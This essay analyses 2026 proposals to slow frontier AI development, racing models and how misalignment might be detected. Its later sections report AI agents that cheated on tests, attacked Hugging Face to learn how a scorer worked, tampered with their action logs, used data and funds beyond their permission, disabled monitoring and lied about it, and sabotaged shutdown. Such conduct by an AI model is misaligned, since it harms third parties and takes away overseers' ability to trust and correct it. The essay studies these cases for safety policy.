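The comparison with bacteria can also apply to today's models, which may differ from a superintelligence as much as they differ from the 2023 models. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust lessons from any system too weak to defeat humanity, and if they are right, two more years of such lessons won't be enough.

Less pessimistic critics also doubt the assumption. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", in which AI turns out fine if everyone does their job well and is moderately cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that careless developers could make things much worse. But he says Amodei asserts that care will be enough without arguing for it. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, thinks that getting the risk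 very low would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doesn't believe the field is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up safety research.

Both could be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that two extra years would cut the chance of disaster from 40 percent to 15 percent. That would be the great reduction promised in the September essay, but the remaining risk would not be very small, as hoped for in the November essay.

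### Three steps and an outline of a law

The first step is to put outside evaluators inside each leading AI company, with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process itself. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators would also make any promise to slow down easier to verify. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

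The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

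The November essay turns much of this into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

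The most specific proposal is to limit the speed of AI research done by AI. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, the fully autonomous research that *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years, so a law has to define which uses it restricts. He suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that an agency should be able to make the wait much longer.

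Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, supports most of this, including the waiting period, but disagrees about how to control the overall pace. Amodei would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. The group would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, as Kokotajlo's 20 percent limit would. Amodei's rule requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable given the present science of risk assessment. Inspectors can measure computing power without settling those disputes, though a cap would also slow harmless research.

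### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for alignment without sacrificing the American lead. But Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He wants an extra year or two, but even a 12-month lead would cover only one year.

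The United States can slow down by at most its current lead, plus any delay in China's progress, without falling behind. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese companies nine months later. The American companies could then take up to nine extra months. For them to take 18 extra months and still finish three months ahead, China would have to be delayed by a year.

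Export controls are meant to provide that delay. In the September essay, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Anthropic had already called for tighter controls in July, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Amodei believes these measures could widen America's lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

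So the two aims are compatible if the controls work quickly enough. That condition is hard to meet, because he fears a catastrophic swarm within 6 to 12 months, and a lead that widens over several years would come too late to allow a delay now. The problem is a little easier if Kokotajlo is right that China would also slow down once it had less American work to copy.

The controls may also hinder the third step. China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry objected too, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that the plan contradicts itself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The controls haven't prevented all cooperation.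 The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the November essay welcomes. But a hotline requires very little of China. Plan A would at least offer China something in return for slowing down.

Amodei's reason for protecting the lead also depends on alignment. He says that the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and that, if they avoid those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a similar dilemma but doesn't limit it to China. Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting about loss of control as soon as he turns to China, which isn't quite fair, since Amodei mentions that risk before military dominance. But Amodei does assume that American companies are preventing such failures, and the incident that changed his mind happened at an American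 company. If these companies' precautions don't work, staying ahead would only make an American system the first to escape.

### Six weeks that may amount to two or three days

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, until January. No incident prompted the delay. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better security against theft than it could then provide. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

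Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next.

The AI Futures Project added the training delay to its numerical model of AI progress. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research and development continue during the six weeks. Staff keep looking for better algorithms and running experiments, with help from existing models, so the training run that starts in January can use what they have learned since November.

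What the company mainly loses is the help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived earlier. Suppose that help would have made research 6 percent faster. Doing without it for 42 days would then cost about two and a half days of progress. (This example is only an illustration and is much simpler than the project's model.)

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and interrupts the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. The table gives the project's median estimates, which come from very wide ranges. The project generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

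| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Even the longer wait is much shorter than a year. Regulators would have to lengthen it considerably or add other limits to get the time he says alignment needs.

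These figures measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but a delay can have other benefits. Six weeks spent making a model much harder to steal could be valuable even if dangerous AI arrived at almost the same time. The larger problem may be that Anthropic acted alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the first essay, quotes the company's earlier statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation now missing.

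### A gift to China, self-policing or too little

The heads of rival companies quickly agreed. OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested after the July incident that companies might have to pace AI development so society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He replied to the September essay within hours, in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), saying that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right."

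President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said that slowing down would hand China an advantage. A few days later, Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea. Trump and his allies consider the safety concerns overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Yet the White House later accepted part of the plan. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

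Amodei accepts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, so his dispute with Trump is partly about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up by slowing down. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is negligible has no reason to give up any of it.

Other critics think the plan leaves too much to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the supervisors inside banks, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because governments put them there and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's backers would hardly be independent, while evaluators earning a fifth as much as the engineers working beside them would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

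The November essay partly addresses this by calling for a law that makes evaluators compulsory, but the problem of pay remains. Karpf also observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slows every company equally would tend to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". This suspicion is understandable, but a genuine safety agreement between competitors would need much the same legal permission as a self-interested one.

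Even before the first essay, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained about companies slowing down whenever they saw fit. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventive controls. Anthropic's six-week delay is open to the same complaint, because the company chose its length and decides when it ends.

Lifland's group wants something much more drastic. It thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. The group would have the United States resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

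In November, Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a verifiable pause that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He thought the chances of this were "very low" but that "we should try" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He considers a worldwide slowdown through national rules, chip controls and limits on distillation more practical (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

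Lifland's fallback is close to what Amodei now recommends. They differ mainly on whether to risk part of the lead by trying for a treaty first, and that disagreement depends largely on whether they expect alignment to take many years or only one or two.

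## Is a lead spent on safety or on more speed?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead and later "cash in" part of it for safety, and Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Both assume that the front-runner will use its spare time to be careful, but it could use that time to get further ahead instead.

### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model of this choice comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

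Only the winner's precautions matter after that. If the winner chose safety level s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ ÷ e. The leader sets its safety to that level, or to 1 if Δ ÷ e is larger than 1.

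If complete safety would take ten months of extra work, a two-month lead counts as 0.2. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win by dropping its own safety level to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because winning that way is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). A four-month lead would cut the chance of disaster to 20 percent, and a five-month lead would remove it. If the teams hated each other as much as the model allows, a two-month lead would leave an 80 percent chance of disaster.

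The next table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to races with two and five teams. It sets µ at 2, so capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
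| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. But extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The risk falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then helps a team less relative to skill.

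In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about the teams' progress surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own, all choose the same moderate level of precautions. Once they can see that the race is close, the leader has to cut its safety precautions to stay ahead. The researchers add that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and that an agreement could take the teams out of this race altogether, so the result may not count against the open research in Plan A. They also recommend joint projects and mergers.

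In this model, the leader spends as much of its lead on safety as it can without losing, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. It also knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A real front-runner may have other uses for its lead and may not believe in the risk, which is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*.

### The accounts in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent at the time of the October vote. The lead is the same in both endings, so its size can't explain why the committee slows down in only one of them.

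In the race ending of AI 2027, the case against a slowdown in October is that OpenBrain's lead is too small to risk. By November the lead has grown to three months. This would be a good time to use some of it for safety, since China now wants a pause too, but OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. If both arguments are accepted, the lead is never used for safety, whether it is small or growing.

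In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its two-month lead for safety work, and by December it is level with DeepCent. (A footnote says the company "burned their lead".) But its first aligned model, Safer-2, doesn't appear until January 2028, so the lead runs out before the work is finished.

The remaining time comes from computing power. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies. The companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent has about 10 percent. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by about 25 percent at first and 40 percent later.

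OpenBrain puts 40 percent of its computing power into alignment training. With its original 20 percent of the world's computing power, that would have left 12 percent for everything else, barely more than DeepCent has. The extra chips raise OpenBrain's share to 50 percent, which leaves 30 percent, three times as much as DeepCent has. OpenBrain can then put as much computing power into alignment as it used to have altogether, and still pull ahead.

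So the scenario mostly shows a lead being replaced. With only its two-month lead, OpenBrain would have fallen behind before finishing its alignment work. The lead can be replaced this way only once, because the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power in the story and OpenBrain gets about 50 percent. The other 20 percent is scattered, in critical use or hard to secure.

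OpenBrain doesn't spend its second lead on safety. By February 2028 Safer-3 speeds up AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's model. Safer-3 describes a possible deal with China that would give both sides more time, which it thinks it could use to reduce the risk of losing control of its successors. The President instead chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". By April OpenBrain is again in too much of a hurry to give its safety researchers more time.

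### How big is the real lead?

Most estimates compare Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed American models that companies have released. The table below draws on CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre; the research group Epoch AI and its tracker, *Open-weight models*; the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

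| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one closed American model | 93 days |

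The choice of benchmark explains part of the disagreement. For the first half of 2026, *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen, so the private-benchmark figure may be more accurate.

The gap has probably narrowed, at least in cyber skills, where AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a widely used ranking of text models. But one ranking is too little evidence for the suggestion in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that a lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Official tests of new models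 can also be imprecise. For example, CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber skills on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

These figures also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the actual lead could be larger or smaller. Chinese companies seem to be holding back their best models more often, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that describes two possible outcomes of the competition with China. If so, comparisons that use open-weight models exaggerate the American lead.

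But American companies have also kept models hidden. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In an older example from a footnote in *AI 2027*, DeepSeek released its R1 model only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 for several months.

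A company deciding how long it can pause without losing its lead needs to know how far its best internal model is ahead of its rivals' best internal models, but it can see only its own. If it assumes an eight-month lead and the actual lead is three months, a six-month pause puts it three months behind. A nervous company will plan for the smallest plausible lead and may conclude that it can't pause at all.

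### What Anthropic and governments want a lead for

Anthropic published its two scenarios in May 2026, four months before Amodei called for slower progress. In the good one, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match that year's big advances until 2029 or 2030.

The company wants this lead mainly so that democracies can set the rules and norms for AI. It also expects the lead to strengthen American cyber defences, deter aggression, spread American AI around the world and give Washington leverage over Beijing. Two of its reasons concern safety. It thinks talks with China about AI safety will go best when the United States is far ahead, and it fears a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant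 to regulate.

These are reasons to want a lead, but none of them requires using it up. In the good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028 and American companies are releasing much stronger models. If a country were using up its lead to work on alignment, the lead would shrink. The "breathing room" in the paper is time to write rules, which could include rules that slow companies down, but the scenario doesn't describe a slowdown.

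The paper's forecast also depends heavily on computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and another that the United States could have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Kimi K3 arrived two months later, which suggests a huge advantage in chips doesn't guarantee a long lead in models. The ChinAI newsletter's response to the paper, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. But Anthropic had warned that smuggled chips and copied models were keeping China close.

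"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This argument favors keeping a lead, whether it is two months or two years. The administration also wants to export American AI systems, another use for a lead that has little to do with alignment.

Bessent's argument depends on what China would do, so it wouldn't apply if an agreement stopped both countries. It also doesn't show that a country well ahead of China would fall behind if it paused briefly on its own. Someone who thought alignment needed three extra months could accept everything he says about the danger of a Chinese lead and still want the US to pause for three months if its lead were longer than that.

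### Do companies with a lead put more into safety?

Figures on safety spending could help settle this, but they are sparse. In April 2025 *AI 2027* estimated that each leading company had between zero and a few dozen researchers working on how to align superhuman AI. Its fictional company OpenBrain has 200 researchers in its most secret project. Of these, 140 work on making models more capable, 25 on security, monitoring and control, 15 on preparing for dangerous capabilities, and 10 on alignment. These are forecasters' guesses, and they count people rather than computing power.

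The number of employees Anthropic moved to safety work in 2026 doesn't show what share of the company's effort goes to safety. To test whether companies with a lead are more cautious, outsiders would need to know how much staff time and computing power each company gives to safety, and how that changes as it moves ahead or falls behind. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could collect this data.

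Companies' behaviour gives some evidence that leads help. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, only to selected partners. Firefox's developers used it to help fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a rival had been about to release a similar model, Anthropic would have had less reason to hold back, and the public would have had less time to prepare. Anthropic was also near the front when it delayed training by six weeks in November.

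The experiment in which falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices also suggests that developers take less care when they are behind. So does the state of safety work in China, where companies have been trying to catch up. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Being behind may not be the cause, since China also has different laws and customers. Still, there is little reason to expect companies in a desperate race to be more careful than companies with time to spare.

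Keeping a model from the public, as in the Mythos example, protects people from misuse, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one. OpenBrain "responsibly" decides not to release Agent-2 so that it can concentrate on using it to automate AI research. Delaying a release can therefore coincide with faster development and do nothing for alignment.

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The slowdown in *AI 2027* likewise follows a leaked memo and public outrage. In both cases people stopped because something had alarmed them, not because they had a lead, though a longer lead might have made stopping easier.

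### A national lead that no company owns

Competition among American companies is the strongest reason to doubt that a lead over China will make developers more cautious. In Anthropic's good scenario, the United States is up to two years ahead, but several American companies share the frontier, so each still has close rivals. The paper's warning about a neck-and-neck race with China applies equally to a race among these companies, which export controls do not address.

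In the 2013 model, a close domestic rival can remove most of the safety that a lead over China allows. If complete safety still takes ten months and enmity between all the teams is 0.5, a company that is six months ahead of China and has no other rival can be completely safe. If a second American company is one month behind, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, even though the United States is still six months ahead of China.

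Companies in the same country might dislike each other's success less than rival governments do. If enmity between the two American companies were 0.1, a one-month lead would be enough for complete safety, but there is little sign of such goodwill. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said the company and OpenAI were racing each other to build self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, defended the company's intentions but agreed that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

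OpenBrain avoids most of this problem because its American rivals start out 3 to 9 months behind, and the government later absorbs them. The real American companies are closer together. America's advantage in computing power may be as large as OpenBrain's, but it is split among competing companies. To use it as OpenBrain does, they would have to merge, as Aschenbrenner expects, or a government would have to make them slow down together.

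Some people at these companies want this. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But a company whose staff say this may still oppose particular rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits.

A lead seems to make caution possible but not likely. A developer with no lead will find it very hard to stop, as DeepCent does. One with a comfortable lead can stop, but usually does so only when a law, a scandal or a frightening test result forces it to. A government that wants to use a lead for safety would do better to set the terms in advance, for instance with Amodei's proposed waiting period, because the people in charge will find reasons to keep going once they are winning.

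The plan to build a lead and then use it for safety suits only those who expect alignment to take months, or perhaps a year or two, even if the front-runner is determined to be careful. In the model, if complete safety takes eight months, an eight-month lead gives the front-runner enough time for all of the work, however hostile the rival. If it takes ten years, the same lead gives enough time for about 7 percent of the work against the most hostile rival.

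## Would misalignment be noticed before a catastrophe?

Plans to slow down only if needed depend on someone noticing a problem. Aschenbrenner would give up part of a national lead when safety required it, Kokotajlo would extend Plan A if alignment was going badly, and Amodei would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A fixed waiting period or a cap on computing power can begin before anyone sees a problem, though officials would still want evidence before lifting it.

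Signs of misalignment can prevent a catastrophe only if they appear, the people in charge believe them, and those people act in time. In *AI 2027*, the signs appear in both endings, and the committee's 6–4 votes depend on whether its members believe them. Aschenbrenner fears that the first notable failures may already be catastrophic, which would leave no time to act.

### What a sign is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why ambiguous signs settle so little. The numbers here are only an illustration. An official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is misaligned, and then a monitor raises an alarm. Such alarms go off for 80 percent of misaligned models but also for 40 percent of aligned ones. The new probability is

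(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.46

So the alarm raises the estimate from 30 to about 46 percent, and the model is still more likely to be aligned than not.

The absence of suspicious behavior is even weaker evidence. Suppose a deceptive model shows nothing suspicious in 90 percent of months and an aligned one shows nothing in 95 percent. A month without suspicious behavior then lowers the estimated chance that the model is deceptive only from 30 to about 29 percent. Twelve such months would lower it to 18 percent if each were an independent test, but the drop would probably be smaller because a model that can hide its aims one month can probably hide them the next.

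The alarm changes the decision only if the official's threshold for stopping is between a 30 and 46 percent chance of misalignment. An official who would stop at 10 percent should have stopped before the alarm, and one who would stop only at more than 50 percent will carry on after it. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the estimate to 63 percent.

### The July 2026 incident

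In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). Many of their tasks were impossible. The test's builders estimated the share at perhaps 30 to 40 percent. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service, and began leaving one another messages there.

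Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

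The agents' main motive was apparently to cheat on a test without being detected. They had worked out the answers within hours, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI's version of the test didn't actually check how agents got their answers.

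The agents' chains of thought contained many warning signs. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it. At least a fifth showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small, obvious trials. They did this to trick the scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

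OpenAI had monitors that could read this reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and suspected an AI agent, but didn't learn whose agent it was until the following week. The table follows OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

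| Date | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents made a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
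| 19–21 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, traced the attack to its own agents and announced it |

The first sign therefore appeared about six weeks before the attack. The second condition failed, in a more ordinary way than in *AI 2027*. The people who could have stopped the tests never saw the evidence, so no committee weighed it and rejected it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

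OpenAI says the monitors it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may slightly overstate how well monitoring would have worked, since the company improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. Still, it suggests that a fairly inexpensive precaution would have given the team enough time to act.

Even afterwards, people had trouble understanding what had happened. Most of the 1,300 or so transcripts were far too long to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and once described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no outright lies but couldn't rule them out. In a worse incident, officials might have to judge a model on evidence that a closely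 related model had selected.

### Nineteen cases, most of them found late

OpenAI has since set up a public page for such incidents, which listed 19 by mid-October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most took place in May or June and that the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest entries are all from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

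In one of these, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to finish a task. Both models questioned in writing whether they should go ahead, and the second decided the funds were "effectively abandoned."

The hospital case also shows how misbehaviour can get past a check. A second model was grading the agent's work, but it didn't consistently treat the break-in as a problem and even marked some of the answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, suspects that graders like this one helped cause the July attack by rewarding cheating in earlier training. In October, another OpenAI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found.

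Some incidents became public without OpenAI's help. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI said nothing about this for weeks. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported outside data showing that the agents' misbehaviour was more extensive than previously known. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had considered the wiki incident similar to problems it had already described, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

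Cases like these have occurred at more than one company. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in these incidents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence.

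More recent cases come closer to that. The trials of falsified records in July were small, but they worked. In October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine tasks, and that one had then denied it. OpenAI said the agents might have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The behavior is very ambiguous, since an overeager assistant might remove a monitor that was in its way and a scheming one might do the same to avoid being watched.

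### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Before 2026 most evidence of misalignment came from experiments. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, had found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of frontier models. The same year Schlatter and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Such results are easy to dismiss as artificial. Results that show good behaviour may be artificial too, because frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated, as Needham and colleagues also showed in 2025.

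Suppose a test catches 90 percent of misaligned models and never flags an aligned one. If a model has a 30 percent chance of being misaligned, passing the test lowers that chance to about 4 percent. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 80 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 18 percent of misaligned models, and passing it lowers the chance of misalignment only to 26 percent.

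The July agents knew they were in a test and spent days reasoning about how OpenAI would grade it. OpenAI calls this "metagaming". The agents guessed wrong and gained nothing from the extra effort, but another model might guess right.

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. That is reassuring for customers, but people who watched only the public product would have seen almost nothing wrong.

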